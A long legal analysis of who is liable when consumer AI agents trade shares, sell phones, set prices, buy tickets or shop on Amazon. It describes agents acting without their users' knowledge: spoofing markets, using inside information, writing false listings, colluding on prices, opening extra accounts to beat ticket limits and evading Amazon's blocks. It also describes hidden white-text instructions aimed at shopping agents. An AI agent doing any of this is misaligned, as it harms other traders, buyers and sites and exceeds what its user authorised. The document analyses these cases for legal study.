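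That last condition protects Maya, who has never heard the word "spoofing". A hedge fund could hardly claim it never occurred to anyone that an unchecked trading program might spoof, because its compliance staff deal with spoofing as part of their job. In a negligence case, a judge would probably compare Maya with a sensible amateur, but here the question is what she herself must have realised. Published experiments with misbehaving agents would not help the SEC much unless she had read them, though a warning from her broker about a suspicious bid would help a great deal.

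The rules for futures are similar. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 bans manipulative schemes that a person uses intentionally or recklessly, and Rule 180.2 bans price manipulation. The lawyers on LexBlog argue that both rules assume a person who can form the required state of mind. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded the firms they regulate that existing law covers AI, but did not explain how intent requirements apply to it.

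The lawyers' point is stronger for Rule 180.2 than for Rule 180.1, because Rule 180.1 covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. A person can be reckless in switching an agent on, or in leaving it on, without planning any of its trades. Rule 180.1 can therefore apply to someone who knew the danger. The anti-spoofing provision requires more than recklessness.

Wilful blindness is harder to prove than recklessness, since *Global-Tech* requires more than knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk. Even if Maya had deliberately avoided finding out about the bids, her blindness would count only as knowledge, and spoofing requires an intent to cancel. A person can know that her software will cancel a bid without intending it to. A jury might infer intent if she kept taking the profit, but the prosecution would have to prove that intent separately from her knowledge.

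In civil cases, the SEC has a better option in Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933, which bans practices that operate as a fraud on the purchaser of a security. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the agency need not prove scienter under this provision, so negligence is enough. Maya sold her 3,000 shares to people whom the fake bids had misled, so the SEC could argue that she negligently engaged in a practice that defrauded them.

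The argument would probably fail for the first episode, when a sensible amateur would have noticed nothing, but it would get stronger with every warning she ignored. The agency could then ask a court for the $180 and a fine of roughly $12,000 per violation at the lowest level. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* predicts this kind of shift from criminal charges to civil statutes, because prosecutors may struggle to find anyone criminally culpable for what an agent did.

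### Is software an "agent, or other person"?

Regulators could also treat the agent's conduct as Maya's instead of trying to establish her state of mind. The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures, has a rule that seems well suited to this. FindLaw lists it under the heading "Liability of principal for act of agent".

The full sentence, in the GPO's 1999 edition of the US Code, covers any "official, agent, or other person acting for any individual" or organisation. It treats that person's acts within the scope of "his employment or office" as also being the acts of the individual or organisation. The word "individual" means the rule covers private people. The rule also imposes strict liability. In *Rosenthal v. CFTC* (1986), a federal appeals court held a brokerage firm liable for its agents' violations without requiring any fault by the firm.

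The wording is hard to apply to software, though. "Other person" implies that an agent is a person, and the Act's definition of "person" lists individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts, but not software. The rule also makes the agent liable alongside the principal, which would be pointless if the agent could not pay a fine or go to prison.

A regulator could reply that the rule dates from 1922, when only people could trade on someone else's behalf, and that Congress wanted principals to answer for whatever traded for them. A court might accept this argument in a civil case against a trading firm, but in criminal cases courts usually resolve serious doubts about a statute's meaning in the defendant's favour.

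If the court instead treats the software as Maya's tool, the bid is her own act without any attribution rule, but a tool has no intent that could be attributed to her. If the court treats the software as her legal agent, its apparent plan might count as her intent, but the statute seems to require a person. Prosecutors need the tool theory to prove the act and the agent theory to prove the intent, and they can't easily rely on both.

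All this concerns futures, but Maya traded shares. In share cases, federal courts have mostly applied ordinary agency law, which poses the same obstacle for software.

Control-person liability does not avoid this problem either. Under Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, someone who controls "any person liable" under the Act is also liable, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. The Commodity Exchange Act has a similar provision, but the CFTC must prove bad faith or knowing inducement. Both provisions suit cases such as a boss who lets employees cheat. Maya controls her agent in the sense that she can switch it off, but the agent is not a liable person, because the Exchange Act defines a person as a human, a company or a government body. Even if a court stretched the definition, she could still argue that she acted in good faith.

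### Taking back the profit

A regulator that cannot prove fault might instead try to recover the profits. US courts can order a "relief defendant", someone the regulator does not accuse of wrongdoing, to hand over the proceeds of another person's fraud. In *SEC v. Cavanagh* (1998), a federal appeals court required that the person have received ill-gotten funds and have no legitimate claim to them. A typical example is a relative who received a fraudster's profits as a gift.

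This remedy would suit Maya's case only if somebody else had broken the law. If a court found her agent's developer liable for the spoofing, the SEC could ask her to return the $180 without accusing her of wrongdoing. But if nobody broke the law, it is hard to see how the profit is ill-gotten.

That seems a pity, because repayment would be a mild and fairly sensible outcome. Maya would lose only what the trick had earned her. But repayment would not always cover the victims' losses, since a different agent could make $180 while costing other traders thousands.

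### The EU starts with the order

If Maya's shares had traded on an EU exchange, Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) would have applied. It defines manipulation to include placing an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or that is likely to keep the price at an artificial level. This part of the article does not mention intent. The omission looks deliberate, because the part on spreading false information requires that the person knew or ought to have known that the information was false.

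Article 12 also specifically covers orders that algorithms place, change or cancel. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* that legislators drafted these rules in 2014 with programs that follow fixed "if-then" instructions in mind. But the wording is broad enough to cover an agent that devises the manipulation itself.

But the word "false" still makes intent relevant. A large bid that the bidder hopes to fill gives other traders accurate information, even if the bidder later cancels it. A 2016 EU regulation that lists signs of manipulation describes spoofing as involving "orders with no intention to be executed". An authority would therefore still need to work out the purpose of the 12,000-share bid but, unlike under US law, would not have to show that Maya had that purpose. It could find evidence of the purpose in the agent's log or in a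 pattern of large bids that disappeared after each sale.

The authority would also need to show that the order was Maya's, since MAR applies only to people and companies. Poelzig and Dittrich, two legal scholars at the University of Hamburg, consider this question for insider dealing and argue that the answer must come from EU law, because the regulation is meant to apply in the same way in every member state. A company is responsible for trades that its employees make on its behalf, so in their view someone who uses an AI within their own area of responsibility must accept its trades as their own. If that reasoning also holds for manipulation, and there is no obvious reason why it shouldn't, Maya probably broke Article 12. She could avoid liability by showing that the bid had a legitimate reason and also followed a market practice that the regulator accepts, but she could hardly show either.

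The consequences of a breach are less clear. MAR requires member states to give their regulators the power to take back profits and to fine individuals for manipulation, with a maximum fine of at least €5 million. Regulators must also consider how responsible the person was. For a single $180 episode, a regulator would have good reason to demand only the profit, or to take no action against Maya.

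Maya is very unlikely to go to prison. A 2014 EU directive requires most member states to make serious market manipulation a crime when it is intentional, so her ignorance protects her from a criminal charge about as well in the EU as in the US.

Poelzig and Dittrich think that ignorance could also prevent a fine. In Germany, for example, an authority must prove a culpable state of mind to fine someone for insider dealing. They argue that if humans cannot predict what an opaque AI will do, the authority cannot prove intent, recklessness or even negligence. That seems too sweeping. Nobody could have predicted the exact bid, but a user who ignored two warnings about similar bids was careless even if they did not understand the model.

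### When the software finds the secret

Insider dealing raises a different difficulty, because the agent may have information that its user does not. Suppose Maya connects her agent to her email and her brokerage account. Her sister, who works at an investment bank, emails her about a client's secret takeover bid. Maya has not opened the email, but the agent reads it and buys shares in the target company.

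In the US, Maya would have a strong defence. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a trade generally counts as insider trading only if the person was aware of the inside information when they traded, and she was not. A person who receives a tip is also normally liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that whoever gave it was breaching a duty.

EU law is less generous to her, at least as Poelzig and Dittrich read it. Article 8 of MAR applies to a person who "possesses" inside information and uses it to trade. They reach Maya in three steps:

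1. The agent's purchase counts as hers because she uses the agent to trade.
2. She possesses the information once the agent takes it in as an input to its decision, even if she never learns of it. It is not enough that the agent could have found the email. It must have read it.
3. The law presumes that a person who possesses inside information and trades has used it. The EU's Court of Justice established this presumption in *Spector Photo Group* (2009).

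To rebut the presumption, Maya would have to show that the agent bought for some other reason. Poelzig and Dittrich doubt that users can do this, because users cannot reconstruct how the model reached its decision.

The second step has a weakness. Article 8 automatically covers company directors, people who learn inside information through their work and a few others. It covers anyone else, including Maya, only if they knew or ought to have known that the information was inside information. Poelzig and Dittrich mention the phrase "ought to know" mainly to show that the basic prohibition does not contain it, but a case against a private user may depend on it. Unless a court also attributes the agent's understanding of the email to Maya, the authority would have to show that she should have realised the email contained inside information.

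Poelzig and Dittrich also propose a defence, which they call "compliance by design". Under Article 9, a company can avoid liability for an employee's insider dealing if it had effective safeguards, such as barriers that keep secrets from its traders. Their proposal would extend this first to companies that use AI and then, by analogy, to private people. The user would have to take reasonable technical precautions, given the state of the technology, the risk and the cost. In a summary of the paper, they give access controls and continuous monitoring as examples.

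Maya could easily keep her email separate from her trading agent, and a court could reasonably expect that of someone whose sister works on takeovers, even though no consumer can monitor a language model continuously. Her liability is harder to decide if the agent finds a leaked document on the web. She cannot filter everything the agent reads, so her defence would depend on whether she chose a product whose developer had tried to do so.

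The agent is still allowed to gain an advantage over other traders by using public sources. A recital to MAR protects research based on publicly available data, and Poelzig and Dittrich apply it to AI. An agent could count cars in satellite pictures of supermarket car parks, predict a chain's sales and trade on the forecast, even if nobody else had thought of it.

### The UK rule

The UK kept MAR as domestic law after Brexit, so Article 12 also applies to Maya's bid if the shares trade in London. A 2010 Court of Appeal decision under an earlier UK statute supports reading Article 12 without an intent requirement. The regulator had fined Winterflood, a firm that quotes prices for small companies' shares, £4 million over trades that distorted one company's share price. Winterflood argued that market abuse required a purpose of misleading the market, but the court rejected that argument.

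The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the present regulator, could therefore treat Maya's bid as market abuse even though she planned nothing. Her state of mind would affect the penalty, since the FCA's policy sets higher fines for deliberate or reckless abuse. The FCA can also publish a statement of censure instead of fining her.

The criminal law is narrower. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, a person who creates a misleading impression of a share's price or market commits a crime only if they intended to create that impression. A person commits criminal insider dealing only if they knew the information was inside information. Maya would have a good defence to both charges.

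### Fines that a program cannot fear

The EU and UK rules make it easier to establish a breach, but that only helps if it changes someone's behaviour. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, distinguishes four situations: someone tricks a trading AI, the AI disrupts a market by accident, a human uses it to manipulate, or it manipulates by itself. Azzutti argues that EU law deters the last of these poorly because the prohibitions are uncertain and liability and enforcement are still too fragmented.

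A fine deters a self-learning trading agent only if its designers build the penalty into its goal. Otherwise the law can influence only the people who build, choose or run the agent. If they expect that nobody could prove they were at fault, they have less reason to spend money on preventing abuse. Maya has even less reason, because she does not know there is any abuse to prevent.

In April 2026, about six weeks before Robinhood launched agentic trading, the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) described a case much like hers in *AI in Capital Markets*. A self-learning program trying to sell finds that it gets a higher price if it places buy orders first. It does not consider whether this misleads anyone, and "merely learns that it works". Telling the program to respect market integrity may not fully solve the problem, since later training can weaken the restriction.

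The AFM holds market participants fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex the technology. It also wants supervisors to define clear standards of accountability before trading agents spread. Its report is an exploratory study, not a rule, and the practical advice suits firms. For example, it recommends keeping records of each retraining and every change to a model's objective. Maya could not produce these records because the developer trains the model, possibly without telling her.

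### Three repairs and their costs

The most direct reform would be to base the offence on effects. Azzutti recommends a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation, within a system of both administrative and criminal liability. This would remove much of the argument about a machine's intent. It would also match what victims care about, since the buyer who paid $1.06 loses the same amount whether the bids came from a crook or from an agent Maya had forgotten about.

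A pure effects test would also punish honest traders, because honest orders move prices too, including orders that the trader later cancels. Cautious people would stop placing large orders in thinly traded shares, where those orders are most needed. Exempting genuine orders would protect these traders, but someone would then have to decide whether each order was genuine, which the reform was supposed to avoid. An effects test is easier to defend if the only consequence is repaying the profit.

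A duty to supervise would shift attention from the trade to what the user did beforehand. EU law already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have effective controls against market abuse. Poelzig and Dittrich want regulators to adapt those controls for systems that learn, using requirements from the EU's rules on high-risk AI, such as risk management and human oversight. A breach of this duty is much easier to prove than intent, because an investigator can check whether the controls existed.

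The duty makes sense for a fund with a compliance department. For Maya, full supervision would mean approving every order, which would leave her little reason to have an agent. Even then, she could approve the 12,000-share bid without recognising it as a trick. A lighter duty, to stop the agent after a warning and keep it off until the problem is explained, would be fairer to private users. But it would not cover the first offence and would depend on somebody sending the warning.

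Another problem with enforcing any duty through damages is that the defendant may be unable to pay. Yadav, in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), argues that automated trading firms can easily cause losses far larger than they can pay for. A private user like Maya could pay even less, and a large loss would quickly make her judgment-proof.

Courts could presume intent, as Ayres and Balkin suggest, or construct it from the agent's behaviour, as Gervais and Nay do. In Jones Walker's summary, Gervais and Nay argue that courts have always inferred intent from conduct rather than by looking inside a defendant's mind, and that they attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds.

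That is a good reply to the objection that the law can't deal with a manipulator that has no mind. But when a court finds that a corporation intended something, it normally relies on what an employee thought. Maya's case involves no such employee, so the court would be attributing to her a plan that no human had.

The US Constitution also limits presumptions of intent in criminal trials. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a judge had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The Supreme Court overturned the murder conviction because the jury could have thought that the prosecution no longer had to prove intent. A similar presumption in a criminal spoofing trial would face the same objection. Congress could more safely create one for civil cases and let the user rebut it. On the facts so far, Maya should be able to rebut it with her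 instruction to "make money" and the broker's record of which screens she had opened.

Hall also wants Congress to act promptly, instead of leaving regulators to develop the law through enforcement, as they did with crypto. In the last article of Davis Polk's series, he predicts that the main question will shift from who acted to which system produced the result and who is responsible for putting it on the market. For Maya's $180, that would point towards the companies that supplied her agent.

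## What if the agent misleads a buyer, fixes prices or shops where it is banned?

Market-abuse law doesn't apply to Tom's phones, and someone selling one used phone has few legal duties beyond describing it truthfully. Once Tom becomes a business seller, he owes his buyers much more, and a consumer authority could act against him over a false listing even if he never read it.

### The first phone

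Someone who sells their own old phone is normally a private seller, and the buyer has to accept most faults, but the description still has to be true. In the UK, the Sale of Goods Act 1979 requires goods to match their description even in a private sale, although only business sellers have to supply goods of satisfactory quality. In the US, a description that forms part of the bargain is an express warranty under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model sales law that nearly every state has adopted, even if the seller didn't intend to give a warranty.

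Tom's buyer could therefore keep the phone and claim money instead of undoing the sale. If an unrepaired phone would have been worth the $400 he paid, his claim is for $150. In England the buyer could also use the Misrepresentation Act 1967, under which the seller pays damages unless he proves he had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Tom would struggle to prove this because he knew about the repair.

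Adding "private sale, no warranty" to the listing would probably not help. A private seller excluded all warranties in an eBay listing for a motorcycle and gave its mileage as 30,000 kilometres, but the odometer counted miles. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2006 that the exclusion did not cover the mileage he had stated.

### When do 40 more phones make a business?

EU law treats a person as a trader if they act for purposes relating to their trade, business, craft or profession. The leading case is *Kamenova* (2018), about a Bulgarian woman who had eight listings on a website. The EU's Court of Justice held that the number of listings alone did not make her a trader. It told national courts to consider, among other things, whether the seller sold in an organised way and for profit, bought goods to resell them, knew more about them than the buyers did, and kept to one type of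 product.

A court would very probably call Tom a trader. Hardly anyone owns 40 spare phones, so he presumably bought them to resell. They are all the same type of product, and he kept the agent running because the first sale went well. No set number of sales makes someone a trader, so he may have become one at the second or third phone, though the first still counts as a private sale.

The UK test is similar. People often confuse it with a tax rule that requires online marketplaces to report anyone who makes 30 or more sales a year or takes more than about £1,700. Tom's marketplace would have to report him, but that does not decide his status in consumer law.

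The US has no single test. Under the UCC, a "merchant" includes anyone who deals in goods of the kind sold, as Tom does by the end. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer and competition regulator, can act against deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", with no minimum number of sales. State consumer laws vary, and many exclude casual private sales.

A business seller's main duties in an online sale are these:

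| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer changes their mind | 14 days to cancel | 14 days to cancel | No general right |
| Phone is faulty | Seller liable for two years, or one for used goods in some countries | Satisfactory quality, with 30 days to reject the phone for a full refund | Implied promise of ordinary quality, which the seller can often exclude |
| Listing is misleading | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | FTC Act and state laws |

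The 14-day right to cancel is especially risky for sellers who don't realize they are businesses. In both the EU and the UK, buyers get up to 12 extra months to cancel if the seller fails to tell them about this right. Tom did not know he was a business, so he presumably told nobody. If the 40 phones sold for $400 each, he could have to refund $16,000 and be left with used phones, even if every description was accurate.

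### A false listing needs no intent

In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a Hungarian cable company that had given one customer the wrong end date for a bill, so he paid for a few days of service he did not want. The company argued that this was an isolated mistake. The court held that one false statement to one consumer can be a misleading practice, whether or not the company meant to mislead.

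Taking care does not necessarily help either. Two years earlier, the same court had considered an Austrian travel agency that advertised certain hotels as available only through it. The agency had made sure that the hotels promised this in their contracts, but they broke the promise. The claim was false and could mislead customers, so the practice was unfair despite the agency's care.

Under these rulings, Tom cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know what the agent wrote, though that worked against a charge of fraud. The claim "never repaired" is false, and it would lead an ordinary buyer to pay more. If his agent repeats it in 40 listings for repaired phones, he has broken the rule 40 times.

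The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes this view of AI agents in general. CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published in March, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed it. The CMA expects them to do four things:

- They should tell customers about the agent if knowing that it is AI might affect a customer's decision.
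- They should train it to respect consumers' rights and to avoid misleading people, including by leaving things out.
- Someone with suitable experience should regularly check what it tells customers.
- They should fix problems quickly, for example by changing the agent's instructions.

Tom cannot train a model, and he is the only person who can check it. But he could tell the agent to disclose every repair, and he could read 40 short listings in an hour. It is more realistic to expect a small phone seller to follow this advice than to expect Maya to monitor a trading agent, because anyone can recognise a false statement about a phone they have inspected.

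Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine businesses for breaking consumer law without going to court. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ten percent of Tom's turnover is only about $1,600, so his maximum would be £300,000. The CMA would probably leave his case to local trading standards officers, who can prosecute some misleading practices without proving dishonesty. A seller has a defence if he took all reasonable precautions, but not if he never read the listings.

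The FTC has mostly dealt with AI through individual cases against the companies that supply it. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, alleging that the company had deceived small businesses about software meant to replace their sales staff. In December 2025 it withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, because it no longer accepted that a tool is unlawful merely because people could misuse it. Neither case involved a user like Tom, but the Rytr decision makes the person who publishes the false text a more natural target. The FTC does not have to prove that a seller intended to deceive.

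### Does anyone check who the seller is?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires marketplaces, except small ones, to collect a business seller's name, address, identity document and payment details before letting it sell. Marketplaces must also make best efforts to check that these details are reliable, so a buyer can usually find a business seller.

These checks apply only to traders, and marketplaces mostly rely on sellers to declare whether they are traders. Tom opened his account to sell one old phone, so he is presumably still registered as a private person. But EU and UK law impose an outright ban on falsely claiming or creating the impression that one is not a trader. Tom could break that rule by leaving his account setting unchanged while his agent keeps selling.

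The US equivalent, the INFORM Consumers Act, has since June 2023 required marketplaces to verify "high-volume" sellers, those with at least 200 sales totalling $5,000 or more within 12 months. Only new or unused goods count, so Tom could sell thousands of used phones without triggering a check. UK tax-reporting rules at least require marketplaces to collect and verify sellers' details.

A seller who gets past these checks may still be noticed. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes the authority's use of AI agents to look for possible breaches of consumer law across the economy. The CMA had recently opened its first eight investigations under the new powers and sent advisory letters to 100 other businesses. Small sellers used to be safe largely because nobody had time to read their listings, but they are becoming less so.

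### When the buyer is also an AI agent

The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published on the same day as the guidance, states that UK consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions. It also describes consumer-facing agents as cautious and limited, which was fair in March but was out of date within months.

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, doubts that the existing rules can be applied to agents unchanged. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises his argument that EU consumer law relies on disclosures that a person is supposed to read and consider. If an agent chooses the product, the person may never see them. Busch also warns that instructions hidden in a web page could cause an agent to buy something its user did not want. He wants policymakers to start designing consumer law for both humans and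 machines.

His point about disclosure can also be argued the other way. Disclosures might work better on agents than they ever did on people, because an agent can read in seconds all the small print that most people skip. That would require sellers to provide information in a form that software can use, and developers to build agents that act on it for the user's benefit.

Hidden instructions are a harder problem because the test in EU law is whether a practice would mislead the average consumer, who cannot see them. Suppose Tom's agent added white text on a white background to a listing, telling shopping agents that this phone is the best available, and a buyer's agent was misled. A court could stretch the test by asking whether the trick distorted the consumer's decision through the agent, and probably should, but legislators could remove the doubt with a one-sentence amendment.

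Tom is still responsible for the false description "never repaired", because it misleads the buyer whether the buyer reads it himself or has an agent read it.

### Two poster sellers and their software

An agent that sells for Tom also sets his prices, and it may communicate with other sellers' agents as it does. The closest precedents involve people who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace.

In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), David Topkins pleaded guilty to agreeing with rival sellers on the prices of certain posters. He had written code instructing his pricing software to follow the agreement. He accepted a $20,000 fine in what the Justice Department called its first criminal case against online price-fixing.

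In the UK case, two companies, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement, according to the CMA. The CMA fined Trod £163,371 in 2016. GB eye was not fined because it had reported the cartel. One of Trod's directors, Daniel Aston, accepted a five-year ban from running companies.

In both cases, people made the agreement and the software only carried it out, so the prosecutors did not need to decide whether software can agree to anything.

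Suppose instead that another phone seller's agent proposes to Tom's that neither go below $380, and Tom's agent accepts without his knowledge. AI agents have made proposals like this in simulations. A US criminal case against Tom should fail, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that criminal price-fixing requires intent. A civil claimant would argue that the agent's acceptance counts as Tom's, much as it would if the agent had accepted a buyer's offer.

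In the EU case *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent the agencies using it a message about capping online discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice held that an agency could be presumed to have colluded if it knew about the message and did not object, but that sending the message was not enough to prove that it knew. By analogy, Tom would have a reasonable defence if the proposal sat unread in his agent's inbox, but a weaker one if his agent replied and changed his prices.

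In *VM Remonts*, also from 2016, a Latvian company had hired an outside adviser to prepare its bid for a food-supply contract, and the adviser used that bid to help write two competitors' bids. The court held that a company can be liable for an outside contractor's collusion if the contractor was actually working under its direction, or if the company could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and was prepared to accept the risk. Both tests suit AI agents well. Tom directs his agent, but as someone selling a phone, he is much less likely to foresee collusion than a retailer with a pricing department.

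UK law normally spares small businesses from fines for minor anti-competitive agreements, but the exemption does not cover price-fixing.

### What if the agents never agree?

Two agents could also arrive at $380 without exchanging a message, because each learns that the other will match any price cut. US courts call such pricing conscious parallelism and do not treat it as illegal by itself, even though buyers pay more. EU and UK law similarly let a business adapt to what its rivals do, as long as they have no contact that replaces competition with cooperation.

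In a market investigation, the UK's CMA can examine why competition is not working and impose remedies without proving that businesses reached an agreement. This is useful when a whole market drifts towards high prices. It would not help against two phone sellers, but they would struggle to keep prices up anyway because hundreds of others list the same model.

A shared agent is more worrying because sellers could coordinate prices without contacting one another. This could happen if thousands of them used the same developer's agent and it set prices using all their private sales data. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. In March 2026 the CMA began investigating hotels over allegations that they shared pricing data through a tool run by the data company CoStar, which is also under investigation, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*. Since January 2026, California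 has banned the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy.

Tom would play a minor part in such a case because he cannot see where his agent's price suggestions come from. The CMA warns businesses that they may break the law if they can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information. Tom could ask his supplier about this, as a large hotel chain can, but he would have to trust the reply.

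### Tickets

Buying can also be unlawful, even if the agent pays the full price. The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 prohibits bypassing a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or maintain the order of its queue. It also bans reselling tickets that the reseller knew, or should have known, were obtained this way. The Act covers concerts, sport and similar public events at venues for more than 200 people.

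The Act does not ban automated buying. If Maya asks her agent to buy four tickets and it waits in the queue like everybody else, there is no violation. If the limit is four and she asks for eight, the agent might open a second account under another name to get past the limit. The prohibition does not require intent, so on the tool theory Maya has broken it. But to get a civil penalty, the FTC would have to show that she knew the conduct was prohibited, or that a court can fairly infer this from the circumstances. Her request for twice the limit would be some evidence that she knew.

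The FTC has so far targeted professionals. In August 2025 it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, alleging that the company used thousands of accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in about a year. European rules are narrower. The EU bans traders from reselling tickets they bought with automated tools in breach of a purchase limit, and the UK offence requires a purpose of financial gain, so neither covers a fan who wants eight seats for friends.

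### Amazon against Perplexity

Most shops have no special statute to protect them and rely on their terms of use to keep agents out. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the main test of whether they can do more. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser contains an assistant that can shop for its user.

Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and in August 2025 it put up a technical barrier. Amazon's complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update to evade the barrier within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity also declined to have the assistant identify itself, which would have let Amazon block it easily. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, but not the shoppers, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

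Users had asked Perplexity's assistant, Comet, to shop in their own Amazon accounts. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found that Comet probably had the users' permission but not Amazon's.

The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company logged in to Facebook with its users' passwords and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The appeal court compared this to a customer lending a friend the key to a safe deposit box. The bank can still throw the friend out if he turns up carrying a shotgun, because it controls the building. A shopper's account is similar, because the shopper decides what to buy but Amazon owns the website.

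The appeals court paused the order a week later, before it took effect, and on 4 August it threw the order out. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision turned on how Comet works:

1. The user gives the assistant a task on Amazon's site.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next.
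4. The user's own browser sends the requests to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user had accessed the site and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". The CFAA punishes whoever accesses a computer without authorization. On this view Perplexity had not accessed anything, so the court did not have to decide whether the users' permission was enough to authorize access.

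The ruling supports the tool theory, but only a little. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including in tort (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The ruling also addressed only whether Amazon was likely to win and was not a final judgment. A different design could lead to a different result. For example, OpenAI's Dots run in the cloud, so their requests to a shop may come from OpenAI's machines and not the user's.

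Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A software industry group backed the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is legally responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

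Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of having misled the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon alleges that Perplexity's own servers contacted Amazon's site, contrary to what Perplexity had told the judges. If Amazon can prove this, the August ruling will no longer fit the facts. For now the case continues without an injunction.

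### Could Amazon go after the shopper?

The August ruling helps developers by treating the user as the one who accesses the site, but that could expose the user to liability. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring the same hacking claims against Perplexity's customers. The judges seem to have wanted to avoid that, since they cited the risk of making shoppers criminals as a reason to read the CFAA narrowly.

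A contract claim is easier to imagine. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse the day before it filed the amended complaint. In a popup, it told customers who sent Muse to the site that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. But the customers made that contract. To reach a developer that never accepted the terms, Amazon might have to argue that the developer induced customers to break them.

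Amazon has little reason to sue a shopper, though. It would have to prove a loss, and a shopper who used an agent to buy a kettle has perhaps cost it some advertising revenue. Closing the account is cheaper than suing and hurts the shopper more. Ropes & Gray cite a case in which LinkedIn won $500,000 from a company that had broken its user agreement, but that company had been copying data on a large scale.

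Goldman sees a dilemma. If courts enforce every ban on agents, ordinary people could repeatedly break contracts without knowing it, because nobody checks the terms of each site an agent visits, but if courts ignore the bans, a shop cannot keep out an agent it has clearly banned. A fair compromise would be to hold users only to bans they have seen. Someone who dismisses Amazon's popup and tells the agent to find another way in has a much weaker excuse than someone who asked the agent to buy a kettle and never saw the ban.

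## What must brokers answer for?

Unlike Amazon, which uses its terms to keep AI agents out, Robinhood allows them, but its terms put the risk on the customer. Anyone who connects an agent must "assume all risk" for its orders, and Robinhood treats every investment decision the agent makes as the customer's own. Robinhood also says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents.

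Robinhood's terms for its own agent are blunter. The *AI Agent Agreement* that employees had to accept before testing the agent makes the user responsible for any spoofing or layering by it "regardless of whether you intended it", though customers may have received different wording. The clause shows that Robinhood had considered that its agent might spoof, so the company would struggle to call a real case unforeseeable.

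### What a contract can shift

Terms like these mostly protect Maya's broker against her claims. If her agent loses $5,000 on a bad trade, she will find it hard to get the money back from the broker.

Regulators are not party to those terms, though. Section 29(a) of the US Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules under it, or the rules of FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers under the SEC's oversight. In *Shearson v. McMahon* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a broker may send customers' disputes to arbitration, but it read the section as forbidding a waiver of the duties the Act imposes. The FCA similarly forbids UK investment firms from excluding duties they owe clients under its rules.

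Robinhood's disclaimer also covers less than it appears to. Robinhood can truthfully say it does not supervise Claude, which runs on another company's computers, but it must still supervise the orders Claude sends because they reach the market through Robinhood.

None of this is much help to the trader who lost $60 on Maya's shares. US courts have generally refused to let private people sue over breaches of FINRA's rules, and since 1994 the Supreme Court has barred private claims against those who merely aid a securities fraud. If the broker failed in its duties, it would mostly answer to regulators.

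### Checks before the order reaches the market

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's identity without checking them first. The rule applies to any broker that trades on an exchange or gives a customer access to one, whether the customer is a hedge fund or a person with a chatbot. Maya's orders are therefore covered, but the duties fall on the broker. (If her broker passes the bid to another firm, which posts it on the exchange, that firm has duties under the rule too, and it knows much less about her.)

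Before an order goes out, the broker's systems must do the following:

- Reject it if it would take the customer over a credit or capital limit set in advance, as Courthouse News reported when the SEC adopted the rule.
- Reject it if it looks like a mistake, because the price or size is out of line or the order duplicates another.
- Block it if it breaks a rule that a computer can check in advance, such as a halt in trading.
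- Accept it only from people and accounts that the broker has approved.

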